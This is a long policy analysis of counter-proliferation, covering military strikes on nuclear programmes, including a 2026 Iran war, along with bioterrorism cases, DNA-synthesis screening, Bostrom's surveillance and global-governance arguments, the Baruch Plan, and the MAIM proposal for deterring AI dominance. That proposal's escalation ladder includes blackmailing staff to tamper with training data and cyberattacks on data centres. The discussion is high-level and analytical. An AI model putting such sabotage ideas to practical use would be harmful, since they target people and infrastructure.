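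The second campaign came eight months after the first, about as long as the first had delayed the programme. The timing may be a coincidence, because the attackers also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and bring down its government, which had killed thousands of protesters in January. But they would have had one less reason to worry if the IAEA had still been able to account for the missing uranium.

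The second war did very little to set back Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA observed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. After two months of war, US intelligence still thought that Iran was about a year from a bomb. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, who had refrained from ordering a bomb, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

The fighting spread much further than in 2025. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) lists Iranian attacks on American bases, Israel and neighbouring states, and on bases that Britain uses in Cyprus, Bahrain and Qatar. Hezbollah joined in from Lebanon. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back at Iran. The IAEA (2026) reports that one strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, and that in May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah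 nuclear plant in the Emirates, which then needed backup diesel power.

Iran also blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a response Fuhrmann had named as possible more than a decade earlier. This caused the largest disruption of oil supplies in history. Thousands of people have died, and by November the Pentagon put the war's cost to the American military at $48.3 billion.

Diplomacy has come close to achieving what the bombing didn't. A June memorandum would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. On 9 November, Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that President Trump was again hopeful about talks. Twelve days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations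 stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) relayed a report that the talks had stalled over the uranium.

### What outsiders know about Iran now

The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile is from 13 June 2025. Besides the 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent, Iran then had 184 kilograms enriched to up to 20 per cent and more than six tonnes to up to 5 per cent. The agency does not know the current amount, composition or whereabouts of any of this uranium, or how many centrifuges Iran has.

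Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr, a power station rather than an enrichment site, in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments insist that no technical or safety problem keeps inspectors away from the other sites. Iran's ambassador replies, in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. Both sides are probably right in part. Inspectors could safely go in, but Iran has good reason to think that their findings would help the next attack.

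If Iran is rebuilding, it may be doing so at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) describes it as a potential site for making centrifuges or enriching uranium, and reports continuing activity there after the first campaign.

Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still denies wanting a bomb. US intelligence believes that it has been seeking the ability to build one quickly rather than the weapon itself, while Israeli intelligence disagrees, according to a CBS News report relayed by Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*. In L'Orient Today's *Iran could enrich uranium to weapons grade if attacked*, a spokesman for an Iranian parliamentary commission says that enriching to 90 per cent is one option if Iran is attacked again, though this could be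 a bluff. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that the war shows it is a mistake to stay just short of a bomb, and that Iran must now choose between limiting its programme and restarting weapons work. Nobody outside Iran's new leadership knows which it prefers.

### What other governments may conclude

The strategist Matthew Kroenig argued after the 2025 strikes that leaders everywhere would now expect a secret weapons programme to end in a confrontation with the United States. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes his view that bombing is a good way to stop proliferation. Kroenig may be right about isolated enemies of the United States whose programmes are easy to find. But most of the countries that might build a bomb are American allies and partners, as CNAS's *What's Making Some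 Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) points out. South Korea's leaders, for example, don't expect Washington to bomb them and worry more about whether it would protect them.

The war gives the Gulf states reasons to worry about that too, since hosting American forces made them targets. Saudi Arabia had already signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, days after Israel bombed the capital of Qatar. The Saudis and Pakistanis had discussed the pact for a long time, so the attacks on Iran can't be the whole explanation. The pact may reduce the Saudi desire for a bomb, if the Saudis trust Pakistan to use its own on their behalf.

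The number of nuclear states has stayed at nine in the eighteen months since the strikes. It is too soon to tell from this whether the strikes affected the spread of nuclear weapons, because Pakistan needed more than a decade to build its first bomb.

### The missing comparison

Supporters of military action can point out that none of the non-nuclear countries whose programmes were attacked (Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran) is known to have built a bomb. China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built one. Others considered attacking their programmes, before or after they got the bomb, but did not.

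However, attackers prefer programmes with a few vulnerable sites and no powerful allies, and such programmes often fail without being attacked. If four in five would have failed anyway, the chance of seeing four failures out of four would be 41 per cent even if the attacks had no effect. Larger wars also finished off the German and Iraqi programmes, and the outcome in Iran is still undecided.

Selection bias can also make strikes look less effective than they are. Attackers may wait until a state seems determined and its programme dangerous, and such a programme will often make further progress even after a useful strike. Iraq might have made its later effort even without the Osirak raid. Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi documents and interviews with the scientists, but no one can observe what Iraq would have done if it had kept its reactor.

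None of the six countries that went on to build the bomb has used it in war. Kennedy's fears about China look exaggerated now, though sixty years without a Chinese nuclear attack don't prove that the risk was small. A fair test of any strike would weigh its drawbacks against the chance that the weapon would have done great harm, and that chance is the hardest part to estimate.

### How the attacks came back to the attackers

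The table sorts the main cases by the four ways in which fighting the spread of a weapon can harm those who do it.

| Case | Further spread | Wider war | Lost inspection or trust | Tools that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Probably, through a larger secret programme | No | Partly, as Iraq hid its new work | No |
| Syria, 2007 | No sign of it | No | Little to lose, as the reactor was secret | No |
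| Sabotage in Iran, 2009–2021 | Probably, through enrichment to 60 per cent | No | Yes, from 2021 | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Mixed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran, 2025 | Unknown | Not at once | Yes | No |
| Iran, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |

Of these attacks, only the Syrian raid did not backfire in any of the four ways. The Allied attacks in Norway did not backfire either, but the Allies and Germany were already fighting a total war, and there were no inspections for the attacks to end.

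The Stuxnet worm, the one clear example of a tool that spread, escaped from Natanz and infected about 100,000 computers, where anyone with the skill could study it. In 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. They used cruder software, and how much they learned from Stuxnet is uncertain, but Iran had at least seen at Natanz what such weapons could do.

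A policy that causes one of these kinds of harm is self-destructive only if that harm exceeds the harm it prevents. Israel lost very little in the Osirak raid, so even a small chance of preventing an Iraqi bomb would have made it worthwhile. But if the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely, as Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests, it was a mistake, though the Gulf War happened to undo its effect.

The invasion of Iraq was almost certainly self-destructive. The attackers suffered enormous losses to stop a programme that no longer existed, and UN inspectors could have kept watching for a new one. The 2026 war also looks self-destructive if judged only by its nuclear results, because it caused no measurable delay and has done great harm to the attackers and their partners. A settlement that removed the uranium could still change that judgement, although the two sides were already negotiating when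 the war began.

The 2025 campaign is harder to judge. The attackers lost little at the time and may have delayed the programme by most of a year. Whether the campaign was worth it depends on how much it contributed to the second war and on what has happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that inspectors last accounted for in June 2025.

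## Stopping small groups, and the authority this would need

The states that bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran knew whom they were fighting. Their targets had cities and armies to lose and rulers who wanted to stay in power, so threats could influence them. Threats work much less well on a group that wants the destruction it is threatened with, or that nobody can identify.

### A cult that wanted the apocalypse

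Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts how the group's founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more abroad. One of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion, according to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999).

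Someone who thinks the world is about to end, and that only his friends will survive, has little to lose from punishment. If he wants a world war, a government that retaliates against the wrong country does what he hoped it would.

But Aum did fear being stopped too early. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons laboratories. It also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it thought police could trace the purchases. In March 1995 it learned that police were planning raids. This time it had a working chemical weapon, and it released nerve gas on five subway trains converging on the station that serves the national police headquarters. The attack killed at least 12 people and injured nearly 3,800. Olson thinks the aim was to kill as many police officers as possible.

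The prospect of a raid therefore made the cult hide in 1990 and attack in 1995. A government with a few vulnerable nuclear weapons can feel the same pressure to use them before it loses them. So for the police, acting early matters much more than threatening severe punishment.

Aum's biological weapons failed completely. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten unsuccessful attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. The best evidence about these attempts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria, and Bleek thinks such experience is hard to get from books. Aum's leader, Asahara, eventually concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to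 trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Many people drew the opposite conclusion from the subway attack. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack has happened since, and biological attacks make up only about 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks.

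This record is good evidence that such attacks were difficult in the past, but weaker evidence about the future, because cheaper equipment and advice from AI could make them easier. Aum's ten failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because even if each attempt had had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, all ten would still have failed about a third of the time. Bleek stresses that repeated failure didn't discourage the cult.

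### Attackers nobody can identify

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes this as the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen. Some Americans suspected Iraq or al-Qaeda, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was an American biodefence researcher. It named him only in 2008, after he had killed himself. He had stolen the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked, so there was no foreign enemy to retaliate against.

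Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are connected with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, say in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that they have found no satisfactory response to a world in which small groups can make very powerful weapons. They worry about weapons that are hard to trace, such as a disease that takes a long time to cause symptoms.

### Choke points and DNA orders

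If threats don't work, governments can try to keep the means of attack out of reach. This has worked well for nuclear weapons. Nielsen retells the story of Ted Taylor, an American bomb designer who thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had plutonium. But plutonium is rare, and governments guard it. Bostrom thinks controlling materials is an excellent remedy for dangers of this kind, but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his "easy nukes" thought experiment.

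Biology lies somewhere in between. Microbes exist in nature and reproduce, so inspectors can't account for them by weight as they do with plutonium. But many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check the order and the customer's identity.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding choke point. They want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep DNA cheap for legitimate customers and stop attackers finding out which companies might let an order through.

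The last of these goals matters a lot. Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen, and each catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who chose a company at random would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught on the first order, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could order from one of them and avoid being caught this way.

Screening in the United States was long voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems.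 Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress (S. 3741 and H.R. 10197) could close this gap, but neither has become law.

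Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but had doubts about their reach. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and that screening is one tool among many.

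Foreign DNA suppliers might screen orders if they want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The nuclear supplier states had a similar advantage, but it came from selling reactors and enrichment equipment that few other countries could make. If DNA synthesis becomes cheap enough for any country to do, the threat of losing access to the American market will be less effective.

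Choke points can also disappear as equipment gets smaller. Benchtop machines now let laboratories make DNA without ordering it. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service than let anyone buy a machine. The American policy instead requires new machines to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This keeps the choke point in place for now, but puts it inside thousands of machines instead of a few companies.

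### Policing that cannot afford to miss

When there is no choke point, governments have to watch people instead of materials. Aum shows how little ordinary police may do even when a group behaves suspiciously. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* describes how residents of a Tokyo neighbourhood complained of foul smells from the cult's headquarters, 41 times on 30 June and 118 times the next day. Officials asked to look inside, but the cult refused, so they checked the outside of the building. People already suspected Aum of abducting its opponents, but the authorities lacked strong evidence. Police took samples but didn't have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

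A search warrant and a laboratory test might have stopped Aum in 1993, without surveillance of the whole population. Bostrom's argument for much heavier policing concerns a worse danger, which he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where a technology such as easily made nuclear weapons would let a few people cause mass destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide.

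Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, through education or better mental health care, would lower the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If one attacker could kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could vary by a factor of several thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers saves civilization only if the number needed happens to fall between the old total and the new one.

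So Bostrom considers how a state might intercept every attempt. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it finds and send police if necessary. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build it, but he argues that something like it may be the only protection against some inventions.

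Even very accurate surveillance would make many mistakes. Suppose it identified 99 per cent of the 8,000 attackers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other people. It would flag about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each real attacker, and still miss 80 attackers. The world would suffer terribly but probably survive if each of those 80 could destroy a city, but the system would have failed if each could release a pathogen that killed billions.

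A blogger might explain how to misuse a scientific result within days of its publication, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", since any later government could turn it on. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could see the data. Bostrom also suggests that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a crueller one built in a panic. That is possible, but governments would have to know in calm times that they needed it.

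### The state that refuses

Even if a country policed its own people perfectly, they could still die of a disease released abroad. Bostrom writes that if one attack can kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack adequate safeguards. Protection from such a disease depends on the state with the weakest safeguards, and even if each of 193 states had a 99 per cent chance of having adequate ones, at least one state would probably lack them.

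A state that fails to stop dangerous small groups might be a well-run democracy whose constitution protects privacy, rather than an enemy or a dictatorship. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. He concludes that some dangers require both reliable policing inside every state and an authority able to compel states that refuse to provide it.

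Bostrom's argument brings back coercion, with a wider range of targets. The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran were aimed at weapons programmes, so a government could in principle avoid attack by not having one. Under Bostrom's argument, even a government without a weapons programme could be attacked because it had weak police or strong civil liberties. Other states could first offer it money, training and equipment, then threaten sanctions. If these measures failed and those states believed that billions of lives were at risk, they would have a strong reason to invade.

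But invasion is a poor way to improve policing. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 after its Taliban rulers refused to hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, which had sought biological and nuclear weapons. The invasion destroyed al-Qaeda's bases there, but the Taliban returned to power twenty years later. In Iraq, the invaders disbanded the army, and armed groups grew in the disorder that followed. A state that shelters dangerous groups because it is weak will probably shelter more of them after a war. As in the earlier model of repeated strikes, each war to remove a safe haven could create the need for another.

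The world already has a mild form of the duty Bostrom describes. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A committee reviews what states report and helps them find assistance. A state that does nothing faces no automatic penalty, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a punishment.

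More control at home may also not make war between states any less likely, since perfectly policed states could still fight a nuclear war with each other. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

### If ordinary uranium were enough

A case between real bombs and easy nukes shows what partial control might look like. Suppose that in 1950 everyone learned how to make a bomb from ordinary uranium, with no enrichment and very little engineering. Governments could still try to guard the mines, ban nuclear power and seize any uranium they found. Individuals would rarely get a bomb, but almost any government and many rebel armies could.

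Guarding the uranium mines would have been difficult. During the Second World War the United States and Britain set up a joint organisation to buy up as much of the world's uranium as they could. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought a shortage of good ore would delay a Soviet bomb for many years, but the Soviets found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and their own territory. In the imaginary 1950, control of uranium would therefore depend on which governments were willing to guard it and what they did to governments that weren't.

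The possible outcomes run from complete central control to none:

1. One world government watches everybody, probably after a third world war.
2. All the major governments form a close alliance and police uranium together.
3. A few empires compete, but none gives bombs to another's rebels, and all of them punish governments that break the rules.
4. Two superpowers suppress the spread among their enemies and encourage it among their friends, and bombs go off in their proxy wars.
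5. The strongest countries guard their own borders, while regional rivals occasionally fight nuclear wars.
6. Large states break up, rebels get bombs, and nobody is strong enough to restore order.

More coordination isn't necessarily better. A world government could be humane or monstrous, and a fragmented world might settle into a tense but lasting standoff.

Strict control in 1950 would most likely have come from empires working together, because Britain and France still ruled most of Africa and the superpowers dominated much of the rest of the world. But this would have kept hundreds of millions of people under foreign rule for decades longer. The bomb would have given them a new way to resist, making empires more eager to keep control but less able to. Moscow and Beijing would also have had to cooperate. If they had armed rebels instead, Western governments would have had to either attack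 them or retreat behind their own borders.

States can coordinate without conquest. The members of the European Union have given up some of their sovereignty voluntarily, and NATO coordinates its members' defence while leaving most other matters to them. But both grew among states that already had much in common, and neither has had to compel a hostile great power.

How much control would be worth having depends a lot on how likely small nuclear wars are to draw in other countries. Suppose a local nuclear war broke out every three years from 1950 to 2020, about 23 in all. The chance of at least one world war would be about 21 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of drawing in the great powers, and 91 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance.

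Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has fought such a war. Other countries would have excellent reasons to stay out and to say so clearly. But they might have allies or troops in the area, or fear that their own missiles would be destroyed next. Great wars tend to absorb smaller ones, but this may be because the same rivalries cause both. If so, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might stay in South Asia, while even a small clash between the United States and China would be extremely dangerous. If nuclear wars stayed local, strong countries could perhaps tolerate them and guard their own ports, but if they usually spread, even a harsh system of joint policing might be safer.

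### The Baruch Plan

The great powers once discussed putting the bomb under a central authority. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international agency would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It would also license harmless uses and inspect every country for secret work. States that broke the rules would face certain punishment, which no great power could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, about nine in mid-1946.

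Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing inspection. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

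The order of the steps was a commitment problem because neither side could bind itself to complete the later ones. Each side's proposal put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the Americans kept their bombs and decided when the control system was good enough. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way to check whether the Soviets were building any.

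The Soviets also expected the agency to side with the United States, which could count on most votes in the UN. Inspectors would have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was after the war. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, and might not have accepted any plan that left him without one. The Americans weren't very flexible either. Many of them thought their monopoly would last, and they tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favoured international control, but by then, as Bostrom notes, they had little say.

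A few people wanted to impose the plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. He hoped the threat would be enough. If the Soviet Union had still refused, carrying out the threat would have started the nuclear war that the plan was meant to prevent.

### What a central authority could cost

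Bostrom argues that universal policing and effective global governance would together protect the world from most vulnerabilities, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Narrower measures protect only against the threats they were designed for. But he declines to say whether the benefits of such central authority outweigh its dangers.

A bad world government with total surveillance might last indefinitely, because it would have no neighbours. People can flee a bad national government, foreigners can help its opponents, and everyone can see that other countries do better. Bostrom calls a world government of this kind a single point of failure, because one harmful ideology or interest group would need to capture only one institution, and could then forbid the experiments that would show people a better way.

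The risk of capture builds up over time, just as the risk of attack does. If a world government had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. Elections, courts and a division of powers might make the yearly risk much lower, but these have failed in many countries, and under a world government there would be no outsiders to restore them.

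Creating the authority could be as dangerous as living under it. Suppose imposing it had a 30 per cent chance of causing a war that killed a billion people. The expected toll would be 300 million deaths. If the authority was meant to prevent a pathogen that would kill four billion, it would have to lower the chance of that disaster by 7.5 percentage points to break even on lives. It might do so if easy nukes had already destroyed several cities, but imposing it is very hard to justify for an invention that nobody has made and that may not be possible.

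Several states have nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so nobody can now conquer the world without unbearable losses. A central authority would need the consent of at least the United States, China and Russia. They could begin with narrow tasks where their interests overlap, such as tracking dangerous laboratory equipment or sharing intelligence about terrorist groups. This would be far easier to accept than the Baruch Plan because none of them would have to trust the others with its survival. But Bostrom's worst cases require the power to compel a state that refuses, and a narrow agreement doesn't provide it.

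### Defence instead of control

Governments could instead reduce the harm from attacks. Vaccines, clean air and good hospitals protect people no matter who attacks, and most of them also help against natural disease. They avoid much of the security dilemma, since air filters in Chinese schools do not threaten anyone in India.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, propose a strategy for the United States along these lines, combining prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Resilience can discourage attacks in a different way from punishment, by making them less likely to achieve anything. This might work even on people who don't mind dying. Aum gave up on biological weapons when they kept failing and turned to chemical ones, which killed far fewer people than it had hoped to kill with germs. (A group that gives up on one weapon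 may of course find a better one.)

The defence needed against a contagious disease can be roughly estimated. If each infected person would infect three others on average, an outbreak shrinks once precautions block more than two-thirds of transmission, and if each would infect ten, precautions have to block more than nine-tenths. Better ventilation, filters and masks could block part of the transmission of any airborne microbe, including one nobody has seen before.

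Vaccines alone would probably come too late. After covid, several governments and vaccine makers adopted the goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every five days, they would grow about a millionfold in that time. Measures that lengthened the doubling time to twenty days would limit the growth to a factor of 32. Detecting the outbreak one doubling time sooner would also halve the number of people infected when the response begins. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

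Even if good defences are possible, nobody may build them. Nielsen explains that safety is partly a public good, so markets provide too little of it. A company that filters the air in its offices protects the families of its staff and everyone they meet, but none of these people pay for the filters. He suggests taxing technologies that endanger others, and discusses the entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technologies in particular. Bostrom makes a similar proposal, and would also slow down dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Generous and colleagues add that governments have always been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never appear.

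Defensive work can spread danger. The anthrax letters came from inside a biodefence laboratory, and every new laboratory that handles deadly microbes adds to the number of people who could carry out a similar attack. Air filters and stocks of masks don't carry this risk, which is a good reason to buy them first.

Defence is enough when it is in place before the attack, works against weapons the defenders didn't foresee, and keeps the damage from attacks that get through small enough to repair. It also has to reach poor countries, where an outbreak could otherwise grow large enough to overwhelm precautions elsewhere. Defences against most plausible diseases could meet these conditions if governments spent enough. They might fail against a disease that spread undetected for years, because nobody would know when to put on a mask.

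Nuclear explosions are much harder to defend against. A bomb does its damage at once, and Bostrom doubts that any technology could make cities safe from bombs that anybody can build. People could live further apart and store food, which would help civilization survive but do little for those near the explosion. The best protection from small groups is still to guard plutonium and enriched uranium. This requires no cameras in anyone's home, and it will keep working as long as nobody finds an easier way to make a bomb.

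## Artificial intelligence as a test of both positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) might help someone find an easier way to make a bomb or a plague. It might also let one great power get so far ahead that the others can no longer defend themselves. Governments therefore have to worry both about AI spreading to everyone and about a rival being the only one to have it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes a different remedy for each danger. It argues that great powers should deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects that would bring it, and should work together to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Sabotage is a form of counter-proliferation, while keeping AI from terrorists requires cooperation,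 and one can accept either proposal without accepting the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might learn to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Its rivals would then be unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the state lost control of its superintelligence, its rivals might die along with everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

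Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. If one system did research 100 times as fast as a person, 10,000 copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

They expect rivals to act before this happens. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. A worried state could respond in five steps:

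1. Spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by blackmailing an employee to tamper with training data.
3. Launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI.

Developers can't easily protect their data centres. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting one above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each step of escalation,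 build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody bombs a site used only to answer customers' questions.

### Whether the threat would deter

A threat deters a state only if the threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain by acting, but sabotage mostly just makes the project fail. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

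Let G be the value of dominance, C the cost of the project and s the chance that rivals sabotage it successfully. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − s)G > C.

If G is 100 and C is 10, sabotage deters only if it works more than 90 per cent of the time. If successful sabotage also did the state 50 units of further harm, it would need to work only more than 60 per cent of the time, but harm on that scale is far more likely to start a war.

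*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. If rivals threaten to attack a recursion specifically, the state has a reason to choose safer methods. If it fortifies its data centres instead, the paper argues, it has less money for research and reveals its hostile intentions. The last inference is doubtful, because a state that merely feared attack would fortify too. Jervis described the same problem with the British and German navies.

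Secret sabotage is also an unclear warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training an AI model is unpredictable even without interference, which helps hackers hide their work. But a developer may then mistake sabotage for a bug and not learn that it has gone too far, or blame an innocent rival for an ordinary bug.

### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. American analysts might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service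 and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

Mistakes become more likely as the number of developers grows. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on the most advanced models. If each had a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a false alarm in Beijing, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year would be about 22 per cent.

Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. They may be right, but rivals would need part of that time to notice the recursion, agree on what they had seen and prepare to act. Arnold worries about Schelling's reciprocal fear, in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to.

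Better spying would reduce the mistakes, but a spy who can tell how advanced a model is may also be able to steal it. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a model among the early steps a worried state might take. The theft would keep a rival from monopolising the capability by spreading it to another state.

One proposal is to have AI itself do the inspecting. Software could examine a lab's code on site and report only whether the lab was keeping an agreement. The host could then erase the software, so it wouldn't retain what it had seen as a human inspector would. This would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Both governments would have to trust the software, though, and Arnold objects that it doesn't exist yet and might arrive too late.

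Critics also object that nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion is a reasonably clear red line, and that vague lines can work too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. But nobody gains commercially by approaching it, while AI companies have strong business reasons to automate more and more of their research. They might move into a recursion gradually, with no clear date on which it began.

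### Whether sabotage would stay small

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, since frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects, and those tools could spread, as Stuxnet did.

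In September 2025, the two authors compared MAIM with American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, which this report calls preventive action. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so the comparison now counts against the two authors' argument.

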